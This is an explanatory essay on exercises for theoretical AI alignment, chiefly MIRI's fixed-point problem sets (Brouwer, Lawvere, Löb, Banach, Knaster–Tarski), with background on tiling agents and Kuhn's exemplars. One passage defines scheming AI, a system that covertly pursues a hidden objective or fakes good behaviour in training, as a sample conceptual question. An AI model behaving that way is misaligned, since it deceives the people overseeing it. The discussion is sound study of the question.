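# Problem sets for agent foundations and conceptual alignment

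## What would a problem set for alignment theory have to teach?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The problem is still unsolved for artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work), as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes. Researchers also disagree about what would count as superintelligence and how dangerous a misaligned one would be. Much alignment research is experimental. People write code, test existing models and attack them to find weak points. A smaller part is theoretical and addresses questions that no experiment on present models would settle.

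Since 2018 several researchers have published exercises for newcomers to theoretical alignment research. Some are proofs about fixed points, which are inputs that a function returns unchanged. Others are drills in spotting a general pattern in an unfamiliar system, or questions about alignment itself. The Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in mathematical alignment with its own problem sheets, first ran in April 2026. None of these has become the standard introduction to the field. Judging them requires some understanding of what the theoretical work is like and how exercises help learners in subjects that have good ones.

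### Agent foundations and conceptual alignment

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research aimed at making advanced AI safe. It studies what an agent is and how an ideal agent reasons, decides and trusts itself. An agent, roughly, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers in the field publish much of their work on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. Approved members post alignment research on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, lists agency, decision theory and abstraction among the concepts these researchers try to make precise.

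A typical question is how a program that can write its own replacement could trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page calls an agent "tiling" if it produces similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* applies the word to sets of properties, which tile if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time.

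The difficulty comes from logic. Suppose parent and child both reason in the same formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The designer wants the child to take an action a only after finding a proof in T that a is safe. By reading the child's code, the parent can establish this much:

child does a → □Safe(a)

What it needs is the stronger statement:

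child does a → Safe(a)

To conclude that an action a is safe because the child has proved it safe, the parent must be able to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which means "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □φ → φ for a statement φ only if T also proves φ. The parent can therefore rely on the child's proofs only for actions whose safety it could have proved directly, one by one, and the child was meant to make that work unnecessary.

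The theorem doesn't stop a parent from trusting a child whose system is weaker than its own, since T plus the assumption that T's proofs are sound is enough to justify trusting T. But then every generation has to be weaker than the last. Logicians and MIRI researchers have found cleverer solutions with peculiar side effects (one such system implies that the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent). The Shallow Review still lists four papers on tiling agents for 2025.

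Conceptual alignment is alignment research done mainly by argument, definition and thought experiment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. They have to judge it by thinking and arguing, because neither experiments nor formal methods can settle whether it is right. Einstein's relativity doesn't count under this definition, despite its great conceptual leap, because observation and mathematics could check it. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record at evaluating conceptual research is fairly weak, but observes that philosophers often agree about which work is good while disagreeing about the answers. This leaves some room for marking a learner's argument without an agreed conclusion.

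One sample question is "What should count as scheming?" *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Other common definitions tie scheming to good behaviour during training. An AI that acquired its hidden objective only after training, and had never faked anything before then, would be a schemer by the first definition but probably not by the others. A learner can't look up the correct definition, but can work out which tests each one would require and which dangers it would miss.

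The two fields overlap. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to formalise agency and a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is core agent foundations work. The paper is full of theorems, and Carlsmith counts mathematics among the subjects that people evaluate well, but checking a proof is different from judging the choice of what to prove. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the research as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical means, when nobody is yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Anyone competent can check a proof about a formal "agent", but whether that formal object resembles the AI systems people are worried about is a conceptual question, and training in proofs alone would not prepare a student to answer it.

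### What people mean by an exercise

Exercises differ a good deal in what the learner can find out afterwards. The successor question can be used for all of them.

One version has a known answer. The learner has to show that no consistent system of the kind described above can prove □φ → φ for every φ. Given Löb's theorem, the proof takes two lines. If the system could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could prove it when φ is "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. Learners can check their own argument against this one. MIRI's fixed-point exercises, which call for proofs of established theorems, are of this type.

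Another version is an open-ended practice task in which the learner lists fifty ways a successor could keep its parent's stated goal and still do something the parent would have prevented. It is modeled on an October 2020 LessWrong post that challenged readers to name fifty ways of sending something to the moon. Counting to fifty gives learners a little feedback, but to find out whether their ideas are any good, they need a second reader, or at least other people's lists for comparison.

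Learners in this field are often offered open problems as practice, such as designing a realistic agent that can trust successors as strong as itself. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* tag includes a February 2025 post in which Cole Wyeth invited readers to take over an unfinished project on how computable agents plan. Attempting an open problem may teach a great deal, particularly with a mentor, but it is a poor measure of skill. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn explains why in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), with the example of a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes. The jigsaw may be impossible to complete, so failing to complete it doesn't show that the player lacks skill.

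LessWrong's *Exercises / Problem-Sets* tag, last edited in February 2021, is defined as "Problems that have solutions (or least some clear feedback loop)", which is about right. This includes the two-line proof, and the list of fifty if somebody responds to the answers, but excludes most open problems. The tagged posts, which include the moon challenge, follow the definition only loosely.

### What a textbook problem set supplies

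A textbook problem set usually has four features, which are reasonable criteria for judging the alignment exercises. It states each task clearly. It progresses from routine steps to problems that combine them. It has answers that learners can check their work against. Finally, it teaches things that later chapters or later research use.

Evan Chen's *On choosing exercises* gives criteria that add detail to these. Chen, who wrote a long introduction to higher mathematics called the *Napkin*, wants exercises to be as concrete as possible. A student can often do an abstract exercise by unwinding definitions and manipulating symbols, and learn little. In Chen's example from algebraic geometry, a line pierces a plane, the point where they meet is deleted, and the student computes the algebraic functions on what is left. The student can draw the picture. Without the crossing point the shape falls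 into two separate pieces, so a function on the whole is a pair of functions, one for each piece. On the plane these are polynomials in x and y, since deleting one point from a plane adds no new functions. On the line they are polynomials in z and 1/z. Chen had already proved the general rule about separate pieces, but reports that it only sank in with this example.

Chen advises moderation in difficulty. In Chen's view, a teacher who sets a hard problem should assume that most beginners will not solve it, and should have a reason for frustrating them. Harvard's Bok Center gives compatible advice in its *Problem Sets* guide, which says that the best sets mix small skill-building questions with complex ones that show what the skills are for.

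Chen insists most strongly on providing solutions. In mathematics contests, a student works on a problem, makes some progress, then reads the solution to see what was missing and adjusts before the next attempt. A teacher who provides no solutions loses the only real chance to give feedback. Chen admits that full solutions take a long time to write. They matter most for hard problems and for beginners, who cannot yet fill in the details themselves.

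The link to later work is close to what Chen calls memorability. More than once, Chen solved an exercise, forgot it, and later needed the same result and had to look it up. An exercise arguably taught nothing if the student doesn't even recognise the statement later.

An exercise can have all four features and still fall short. Chen distinguishes between checking whether a student understands something and helping the student to understand it. A standard task in measure theory, extending a measure to sets that differ from measurable ones by something negligible, is clear, solvable and useful later. Chen rates it only "okay", because it suits someone who has already grasped measures better than someone meeting them for the first time. The same doubt applies to any alignment exercise that people with a mathematics degree find easy and everyone else finds impossible. (Chen would also like exercises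 to be enjoyable, which is good advice but hard to judge from the outside.)

### How solved problems teach a science

Kuhn thought that beginners learn what a theory is about by working through concrete problems. The usual view is that they learn the theory first and then do problems to become quicker at applying it. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn introduced the word "exemplars" for the solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, together with some of the solutions that working scientists find in journals.

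Students commonly complain that they read a chapter, feel they have understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. They usually make progress once they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Applying Newton's second law, f = ma, takes more than plugging in numbers. For a falling body the law becomes mg = m·d²s/dt², where s is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml·d²θ/dt². For a gyroscope the resemblance to f = ma is even harder to see. The formula does not specify which things in a given situation are the forces and masses, and people learn to identify them from one worked case after another.

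Research can advance in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and learned to see a pendulum as a similar case. Huygens then analysed a solid swinging body as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli treated water running out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum and obtained the speed of the jet. The law behind these solutions was "actual descent equals potential ascent", and Kuhn remarks that this sentence would be nearly useless to someone who did not know the problems. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this process reasoning by analogy, with a solved problem as the template for related ones.

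However, a community has to accept certain solutions as models before teachers can hand them on as exemplars. Kuhn contrasts this with a field before its first shared paradigm, now called preparadigmatic, which has no agreed methods, problems or standards of success. Before Newton, for example, several schools held rival theories of light. Each writer on optics had to start again from the foundations, chose which observations to explain, and wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn still regarded these writers as scientists and credited them with real discoveries. He also conceded that the contrast was too schematic, since each school had something like a paradigm of its own.

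People often describe agent foundations as preparadigmatic. In a dialogue about how chaos theory acquired its paradigm, Alex Altair and Elizabeth found it unclear what the label means for a subject that resembles mathematics more than science. Kuhn set mathematics apart as a field whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Someone writing exercises can therefore borrow excellent exemplars from mathematics for half of the work, which is proving theorems. The disagreements are about the other half, which is deciding which formal objects are worth proving theorems about.

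Altair wrote that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to the research. In the comments under the essay, one critic answered that only experiments can show whether the mathematics describes anything, and that a theory of agency can already be tested on humans and current AI models. Another commenter pointed to Turing machines, information theory and Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity as products of thought and mathematics. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because scientists went on to check and correct them against observation. Three months later, after reading the discussion, TristanTrim (2025) concluded in *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* that it "isn't well settled" what agent foundations is.

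## What do MIRI's fixed-point exercises ask a learner to prove?

In November 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted three sets of exercises on fixed-point theorems to the Alignment Forum. Sam Eisenstat helped develop them. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every function f of a particular kind has a fixed point, an x for which f(x) = x. The sequence's contents page, *Fixed Points*, gives the number of exercises as about thirty, but there are 36: thirteen on topology, thirteen on diagonal arguments and ten on iteration.

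Garrabrant wrote the exercises with a common question in mind, which was what mathematics to study to get into agent foundations. One of Garrabrant's two answers was to take the introductory class in every subfield, since the later classes had been much less helpful. The other was to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. These are nearly the same advice, because the theorems are spread across so many subfields. The follow-up post, *Fixed Point Discussion*, divides pure mathematics into five subfields and gives a key theorem in each: Lawvere's in algebra, Banach's in analysis, Brouwer's in topology, Gödel's in logic and Sperner's lemma in combinatorics.

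Garrabrant admitted that the exercises have no direct connection to AI safety but recommended them as preparation for thinking about agent foundations. They assume little more than a first course in logic, set theory, topology and computability, with web searches to fill the gaps. That is about right for the early problems but optimistic for several later ones. Readers could work through the exercises in a MIRIx group, a local group that studies MIRI's research, or alone, posting questions when stuck. They could also use them as a target while learning introductory mathematics, or skip to the discussion and then try MIRI's papers. Garrabrant also invited readers to look for mistakes. Participants in the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP), who tested the problems before publication, had already found some.

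### From a coloured path to Brouwer's theorem

The topological set begins with a puzzle that needs no mathematical background. A row of points has an edge between each neighbouring pair, and every point is coloured blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The learner has to prove that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours. For example, if five points are coloured blue, blue, green, blue, green, there are three such edges: the second, third and fourth. The number is always odd because the colour switches at each of these edges, and an even number of switches starting from blue would end on blue.

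This is the one-dimensional case of Sperner's lemma. Garrabrant's next two problems use it to prove the intermediate value theorem (a continuous function that starts at or below zero and ends at or above zero must equal zero somewhere) and then to find fixed points. The colouring also gives a fixed point directly.

Take a continuous function f from the interval [0,1] to itself. Mark some evenly spaced points, and colour a point x blue if f(x) > x, so that f moves it right, and green if f(x) < x, so that f moves it left. If f leaves a marked point where it is, the search is over. Otherwise 0 must be blue, since there is nothing to its left, and 1 must be green. Suppose f takes these values, with straight lines between them:

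f(0) = 0.5, f(0.25) = 0.5, f(0.5) = 0.3, f(0.75) = 0.9, f(1) = 0.6

The colours are again blue, blue, green, blue, green. The graph of f has to cross the line y = x between a point that moves right and a neighbour that moves left. It crosses three times, once on each two-coloured edge, at about 0.39, 0.64 and 0.82.

For a general continuous function, the proof repeats the colouring with more and more points. Dividing the interval into n edges gives at least one two-coloured edge of length 1/n, and the proof picks one such edge for each n. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which Garrabrant lets the learner assume, states that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence, so some subsequence of the blue ends converges to a point x. The green ends of the same edges are only 1/n away, so they also converge to x. Every blue end satisfies f(b) > b, so by continuity f(x) ≥ x. The same argument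 with the green ends gives f(x) ≤ x, so f(x) = x.

The learner also has to explain why the result fails on the open interval (0,1). The function f(x) = x/2 maps that interval into itself, but its only fixed point on the number line is 0, which is outside the interval.

A simpler proof would halve the interval repeatedly, each time keeping the half whose ends have different colours. Several readers wondered why they needed the lemma. The lemma becomes useful in two dimensions, where repeated halving has no obvious counterpart. There, the learner takes a large triangle divided into n² small ones, with every vertex coloured red, green or blue. The bottom edge has no red vertices, the left edge no green and the right edge no blue. The learner must prove that an odd number of the small triangles have vertices of all three colours.

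One proof counts the blue–green sides of the small triangles. The bottom edge of the large triangle uses only blue and green. Its left corner must be blue, because that corner also lies on the left edge, and its right corner must be green. By the path puzzle, the bottom edge therefore contains an odd number of blue–green sides. The other two edges contain none. Adding up the blue–green sides of every small triangle counts each interior side twice and each boundary side once, so the total is odd. A triangle with all three colours has exactly one blue–green side, a triangle that uses both blue and green but no third colour has two, and every other triangle has none. The number of three-coloured triangles must therefore be odd.

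Garrabrant then has the learner repeat the limiting argument. The learner colours each point of the triangle by the direction in which f moves it, with one colour for each third of the compass. A point on the bottom edge can't move down and out of the triangle, so it never gets the colour for "down", and the other edges obey similar rules. Ever finer subdivisions produce three-coloured triangles that shrink towards a single point. Arbitrarily close to that point, f moves points in all three directions, which continuity allows only if f doesn't move the point itself.

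The result for the triangle extends easily to any compact convex set in the plane, meaning a bounded region that includes its boundary and has no dents or holes. A learner can enclose the region S in a large triangle, send each point of the triangle to the nearest point of S, and then apply f. This combined map has a fixed point, which must lie in S because every output does. The first step leaves points of S where they are, so this point is also a fixed point of f. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in two dimensions, and two later problems extend Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem to any number of dimensions. Ordinary mathematics courses assign the same material. For example, Charles University's *Topological methods in combinatorics* (2024) pairs Brouwer's theorem with Sperner's lemma in a single class sheet.

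### When no continuous choice exists

In Problem 8, the learner reflects on how little these proofs reveal about where the fixed point is, and then looks for a family of functions f_t that changes continuously with a number t between 0 and 1, but for which no choice of a fixed point for each function varies continuously with t.

One such family is

f_t(x) = x + ½ − t, cut off at 0 and 1

For t below ½, the function moves every point below 1 to the right, so 1 is the only fixed point. For t above ½, it moves every point above 0 to the left, so 0 is the only fixed point. At t = ½, every point is fixed. Any rule for choosing a fixed point must therefore jump from 1 to 0 as t passes ½, whichever point it chooses at ½.

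The example may look like a trick that depends on the moment when every point is fixed. It doesn't. The S-shaped curves

f_t(x) = 1/(1 + e^(10(t − x)))

never have more than three fixed points. For small t there is a single one, near 1. As t rises past about 0.32, two more appear lower down, and at about 0.68 the upper one merges with the middle one and both vanish. A continuous choice has to start at the top and stay there, and it has nowhere to go when the top one disappears.

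*Fixed Point Discussion* calls topological fixed points non-constructive and warns that theories built on them have the same problem. A theorem of this kind proves that Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) exist, but they can be numerous and hard to compute, with no principled way to choose between them. A commenter added that some computable continuous function from the unit square to itself has no computable fixed point. Problem 8 is one of the better exercises in the sequence because it has a definite answer and also teaches something about how useful the theorems are.

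### Kakutani's theorem

The topological exercises end with functions that assign a set f(x) to each x. A fixed point of such a function is an x that belongs to f(x). Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point when f maps points of a compact convex set to subsets of it, each f(x) is nonempty and convex, and the graph of f is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points.

The set-valued function on [0,1] that sends every x below ½ to {1}, every x above ½ to {0}, and ½ to the whole interval has exactly one fixed point, ½. A single-valued function with the same jump would have no fixed point unless its value at ½ were ½. Filling in the jump with a vertical segment makes the graph cross the line y = x. Garrabrant gives the mirror image, which has three fixed points and so shows less clearly why the interval in the middle matters.

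The proof approximates the set-valued function f by continuous functions. In the example, these drop from 1 to 0 along steeper and steeper ramps. Each has a fixed point xₙ by Brouwer's theorem, so (xₙ, xₙ) lies on its graph. The graphs approach the graph of f in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of either graph to the other graph. A subsequence of the points (xₙ, xₙ) therefore converges to a point (x, x) on the graph of f, so x belongs to f(x).

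The learner must then show that every function covered by Kakutani's theorem has such approximations, which is probably the hardest problem in the sequence. In a long hint, Garrabrant suggests cutting the domain into small cubes, placing a half-sized cube inside each, defining a continuous function on these inner cubes and joining the pieces. One reader who solved the problem could not see how the hint was supposed to work and found a different proof.

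### Diagonal arguments

The second problem set starts with Cantor's theorem that the elements of a set can't be matched one-to-one with its subsets. Suppose someone assigns a subset of {a, b, c} to each element: {a, b} to a, {c} to b, and {a, c} to c. Only b is missing from its own subset, so the set of all such elements is {b}. This set differs from a's subset on whether it contains a, from b's on whether it contains b, and from c's on whether it contains c, so it wasn't assigned to any element. The same construction produces an unassigned subset for every such assignment, including those on infinite sets.

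Membership is a yes-or-no matter, and the argument works by swapping yes and no. The learner next replaces yes and no by any set T of values, and the swap by any function f from T to T that has no fixed point. Let g assign to every s in a set S a function g(s) from S to T. Define

h(s) = f(g(s)(s))

If h were on the list, it would equal g(s′) for some s′. Evaluating both at s′ gives g(s′)(s′) = f(g(s′)(s′)), so f would have a fixed point. This contradicts the assumption that f has none, so h is not on the list.

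Problem 3 is to read this argument in the other direction. If g does cover every function from S to T, then every f from T to T has a fixed point, which the proof gives as g(s′)(s′). This is Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which William Lawvere published in 1969 in the language of category theory. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it with ordinary sets and functions and derives Russell's paradox, the liar paradox and many other results from the same few lines. Yanofsky sees the paradoxes as limitations, because a contradiction appears only when somebody assumes that a system can do what the theorem rules out.

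The positive version applies to almost no plain sets, though, because any set with two or more elements has a function that moves every element, so no g can cover all the functions. Yanofsky points out that this changes when the sets have extra structure and only functions that respect it are allowed. This explains the choice of the next three exercises, which would otherwise seem unrelated.

Two of the exercises are about computable functions. The learner shows that no computable procedure can map strings of text to computable true-or-false functions so that every such function appears. It follows that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program halt(x, y) could always determine whether program x stops on input y. Fixing x gives a computable true-or-false function of y. Every computable true-or-false function r would arise this way, because we can write a program that stops on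 the inputs where r is true and loops forever on the rest. So halt would give us the kind of procedure that the learner has just shown to be impossible.

The third exercise is about continuous functions into a circle. Rotating a circle slightly is continuous and moves every point, so no space X can map continuously onto the space of continuous functions from X to the circle. The same argument fails for an interval because, by Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant considers whether a suitable X exists for an interval in his research posts.

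### Self-reference and g(x) = f(x(x))

After so much abstraction, the learner gets to write some code. A quine is a program that prints its own source text. Here is one in Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first part stores a template, and the second part inserts a copy of the template into itself. A program can't just quote its own text in full, since the quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on forever. Using one string both as the template and as the text to insert avoids this. A follow-up exercise is to write a program that applies a given function to its own source, for instance by printing it backwards. With the template method, this only requires adding `[::-1]` after the filled-in text in both parts.

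*Fixed Point Discussion* boils all of this down to one construction. Treat x as the code of a function, and write x(x) for the result of running x on its own code. Given f, define

g(x) = f(x(x))

Substituting g for x gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Garrabrant calls this "a weird trick" but a very important one.

If f swaps true and false, it has no fixed point, and g(g) would have to equal its own opposite. A computer evaluating g(g) never returns an answer, because it must first evaluate g(g) again. The construction therefore either produces a fixed point or proves that one of its assumptions cannot hold.

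| Exercise | What x(x) stands for | What f does | What g(g) turns out to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | whether x is in its own subset | swaps yes and no | impossible, so the list misses a subset |
| Halting problem | program x's answer about its own text | swaps true and false | impossible, so no halting tester exists |
| Quine | the program made by filling template x with itself | makes a program that prints a given program | a program that prints itself |
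| Gödel's theorem | formula x applied to its own code number | says "this is not provable" | a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability |
| Löb's theorem | formula x applied to its own code number | says "if this is provable, then A" | the sentence L used in the proof below |
| Tarski's theorem | formula x applied to its own code number | says "this is not true" | impossible, so arithmetic can't define its own truth |

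(For the quine, "equal" has to mean "behaves the same way", because a program and the instruction to print it are different texts.)

The step from programs to logic is the diagonal lemma. Gödel gave every formula a code number, which lets statements about numbers double as statements about formulas. The lemma states that for any formula φ with one free variable there is a sentence ψ for which arithmetic proves

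ψ ↔ φ(code number of ψ)

In effect, ψ means that ψ itself has the property φ. The learner derives a version of the lemma by letting g(x) be the formula "φ holds of the result of substituting x's own number into x" and then applying g to its own number.

Tarski's theorem follows from the diagonal lemma in one more line. If some formula True(x) held of exactly the true sentences, the lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is not true. That sentence would be true if and only if it was false, so no such formula exists.

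### Löb's theorem, step by step

Löb's theorem, the obstacle to an agent trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does, began as an answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and in 1952 Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb showed three years later that all such sentences are provable, and so true. This follows directly from his general theorem, which he proved for Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers.

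Sevilla Molina's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the argument with a joke. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus." Suppose S is provable. Then "I am Santa Claus" is also provable, since it follows from S and the fact that S is provable. If provable sentences are true, I am Santa Claus. So if S is provable, I am Santa Claus, which is what S asserts. This proves S, so S is provable, and therefore I am Santa Claus.

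The faulty step is the one from "it is provable that I am Santa Claus" to "I am Santa Claus". A formal system can't take that step in general. Löb's theorem says that if a system can take it for a particular sentence A, the joke argument works for A and the system proves A.

In the formal version, □A again means "T proves A", with Peano arithmetic or a similar theory as T. Garrabrant supplies the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability:

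- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

The first fact means that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T. The second means that T proves that if A and A → B are both provable in T, then so is B. The third means that T proves the first fact about itself. The learner has to show that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

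1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). This is the Santa Claus sentence, with A as the conclusion.
2. In particular, T proves L → (□L → A). By the first fact, T also proves that this is provable: □(L → (□L → A)).
3. By the second fact, T proves □L → □(□L → A).
4. By the second fact again, T proves □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A). Combining this with step 3, T proves □L → (□□L → □A).
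5. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. This supplies the condition □□L in step 4, so T proves □L → □A.
6. T proves □A → A by assumption. Therefore T proves □L → A.
7. But □L → A is equivalent to L, by step 1. Therefore T proves L.
8. By the first fact, T proves □L. Together with step 6, this means that T proves A.

The assumption enters only once, in step 6. Without it, the argument stops at □L → □A, which is harmless.

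Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is "0 = 1", because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to saying that T is consistent. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's in this way. Garrabrant sets Gödel's theorem first, as problem 10, but its natural proof needs the three facts about provability, which the exercises don't list until problem 11.

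*Exercises for Mathematical Logic* (2026), a sheet for a logic course, covers the diagonal lemma, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem as three consecutive problems. Each has a hint, and Löb's theorem has two. Students can generalise their proof of Gödel's second theorem, or they can apply that theorem directly to T with "not A" added as an extra assumption. The second hint is worth trying for someone stuck on Garrabrant's version, because it turns the proof into an argument by contradiction. If T doesn't prove A, then T plus "not A" is consistent. But if T also proves □A → A, then T plus "not A" proves that A is unprovable in T. This is the same as proving its own consistency, which a consistent theory can't do, by Gödel's theorem.

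### Contractions and Banach's theorem

The fixed points in the third set are ones that a learner can find by repetition. A function f is a contraction if there is a number q below 1 such that applying f shrinks the distance between any two points to at most q times what it was. For f(x) = −x/2, q is ½. Starting from 8, the sequence runs

8, −4, 2, −1, ½, −¼, …

and closes in on 0, the only fixed point. Any other starting number leads to the same place.

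Banach's theorem states that this always happens in a complete metric space, which is a space with a notion of distance and no missing limit points. If the first step has length c, the second has length at most qc, the third at most q²c, and so on. After n steps, all the remaining steps together cover at most

c·qⁿ/(1 − q)

This shrinks to zero exponentially fast, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. There can't be a second fixed point, because f shrinks the distance between any two distinct points but would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged.

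The learner then has to find out whether the number q is really necessary. A weak contraction brings every pair of distinct points closer together, but not by any guaranteed proportion. An example without a fixed point is

f(x) = x + 1/x on [1, ∞)

Let f(x) = x + 1/x for x ≥ 1. Applying f to two different points x and y multiplies the distance between them by 1 − 1/(xy), which is always below 1. This factor approaches 1 as x and y grow, so no single q below 1 bounds it for every pair. The function has no fixed point, because f(x) is always larger than x. Starting from 1, repeatedly applying f gives 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9 and about 3.24. The steps keep getting shorter, but the sequence still grows without limit, because each step raises x² by more than 2, so x is larger than √(2n) after n steps.

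Two applications follow. Gradient descent is the method of looking for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, and most machine learning relies on some version of it. The learner shows that for a bowl-shaped function whose curvature stays within positive bounds, one small enough step is a contraction, so the method converges exponentially fast. For the function x², a step of size 0.1 times the slope takes x to 0.8x. (Training a neural network involves functions of a much less convenient shape, and the theorem doesn't cover them.)

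The other application is to Markov chains, systems that move between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a sunny day follows a sunny day with probability 0.9 and a rainy day with probability 0.5. If p is today's probability of sun, tomorrow's is 0.5 + 0.4p, which is a contraction with q = 0.4. If today is sunny, the probability of sun on successive days is 1, 0.9, 0.86, 0.844 and so on, approaching 5/6. The learner proves that any chain settles into one long-run distribution in the same way if it has finitely many states and every state can lead to every other in a single step.

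### Order instead of distance

The remaining problems replace distance with order. A function is monotonic if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). If x ≤ f(x), applying f to both sides gives f(x) ≤ f(f(x)), and repeating this gives an ascending chain. In a finite set, the chain must eventually stop increasing, and the element where it stops is a fixed point.

Suppose, for example, that page a of a small website links to b, b links to c, and page d links only to itself. For any set X of pages, let f(X) contain a and every page that some page in X links to. Applying f repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {a}, {a, b}, and {a, b, c}, after which the set stops changing. This final set contains the pages a visitor can reach from a, and it is the smallest fixed point of f. The only other fixed point is {a, b, c, d}, where d remains because it links to itself.

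The Knaster–Tarski theorem extends this to infinite collections. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of any set, ordered by inclusion, are an example. The theorem is that the fixed points of a monotonic function on a complete lattice also form a complete lattice, so the function has at least one fixed point.

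The proof starts with any group of fixed points and their least upper bound u in the whole lattice, which may not itself be a fixed point. Since u is above each x in the group, f(u) is above f(x) = x, so f(u) is also an upper bound. Therefore u ≤ f(u), and applying f repeatedly gives a chain u ≤ f(u) ≤ f(f(u)) and so on. In an infinite lattice, the chain may have to continue past infinitely many steps. After each endless run of steps, the next term is the least upper bound of all the earlier ones. In the previous problem, Garrabrant has the learner define such chains using ordinals, the numbers that continue counting beyond the infinite. The chain eventually stops at a fixed point v. If w is any other fixed point above the whole group, then u ≤ w, so f(u) ≤ f(w) = w, and every later term is also at most w. So v is the least upper bound among the fixed points. The same argument with the order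 reversed covers greatest lower bounds.

This proof doesn't use continuity, so every increasing function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, even if its graph jumps. The graph starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it. An increasing function can only jump upwards, so its graph can't get from above the line to below it without meeting it. The example for Kakutani's theorem needed its vertical segment because it jumped downwards.

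In the last two problems the theorem produces a result that doesn't appear to be about fixed points at all. According to the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem, if A fits inside B without overlaps and B fits inside A without overlaps, then the two can be matched one to one. Let f map A into B and g map B into A, each sending different elements to different places. For a subset X of A, define

h(X) = A − g(B − f(X))

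Enlarging X enlarges f(X), which shrinks the rest of B and so enlarges h(X). So h is monotonic and has a fixed point A′. We can use f to match the elements of A′ with elements of B, and the inverse of g to match the rest of A. If A and B are both the whole numbers from 0 and both maps add 1, applying h repeatedly from the empty set gives {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and eventually all the even numbers. The matching swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on.

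### The sets as teaching material

Most of the problems are stated clearly enough that two mathematicians would agree on what counts as a solution. In the diagonal lemma exercise, however, Garrabrant writes Syn(A, B) for a class of functions between sets of sentences, then uses a set of pairs of formulas as A. At least one reader could not tell in what sense a set of pairs was a set of sentences. Another problem, on finite ordered sets in *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, contained a redundant condition, which Garrabrant removed after a reader pointed it out. A few prompts have no definite answer, such as the last one in the diagonal set, which is an invitation to think about how all the exercises are related.

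The sequence's great strength is how its exercises build on each other, especially in the topological set. Learners use the path puzzle in the argument for the interval and its two-dimensional version in the argument for the triangle, which leads to Brouwer's theorem and then Kakutani's. By the time they reach a famous theorem, they have already built most of the proof. The coloured triangles, the quine and the search for a weak contraction with no fixed point also support Evan Chen's preference for concrete exercises. The difficulty is uneven. Writing a quine takes an afternoon, while the approximation step in Kakutani's theorem would be a serious assignment in a graduate course.

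The posts contain no solutions. Garrabrant asked readers to put theirs in the comments, hidden behind spoiler tags, and warned that reading the discussion post first would take away much of the exercises' value. Because the theorems are standard, a learner can find proofs of nearly all of them in textbooks or encyclopedias. These proofs are less useful to a learner who is halfway through their own, since a textbook may prove Brouwer's theorem, for example, in a completely different way.

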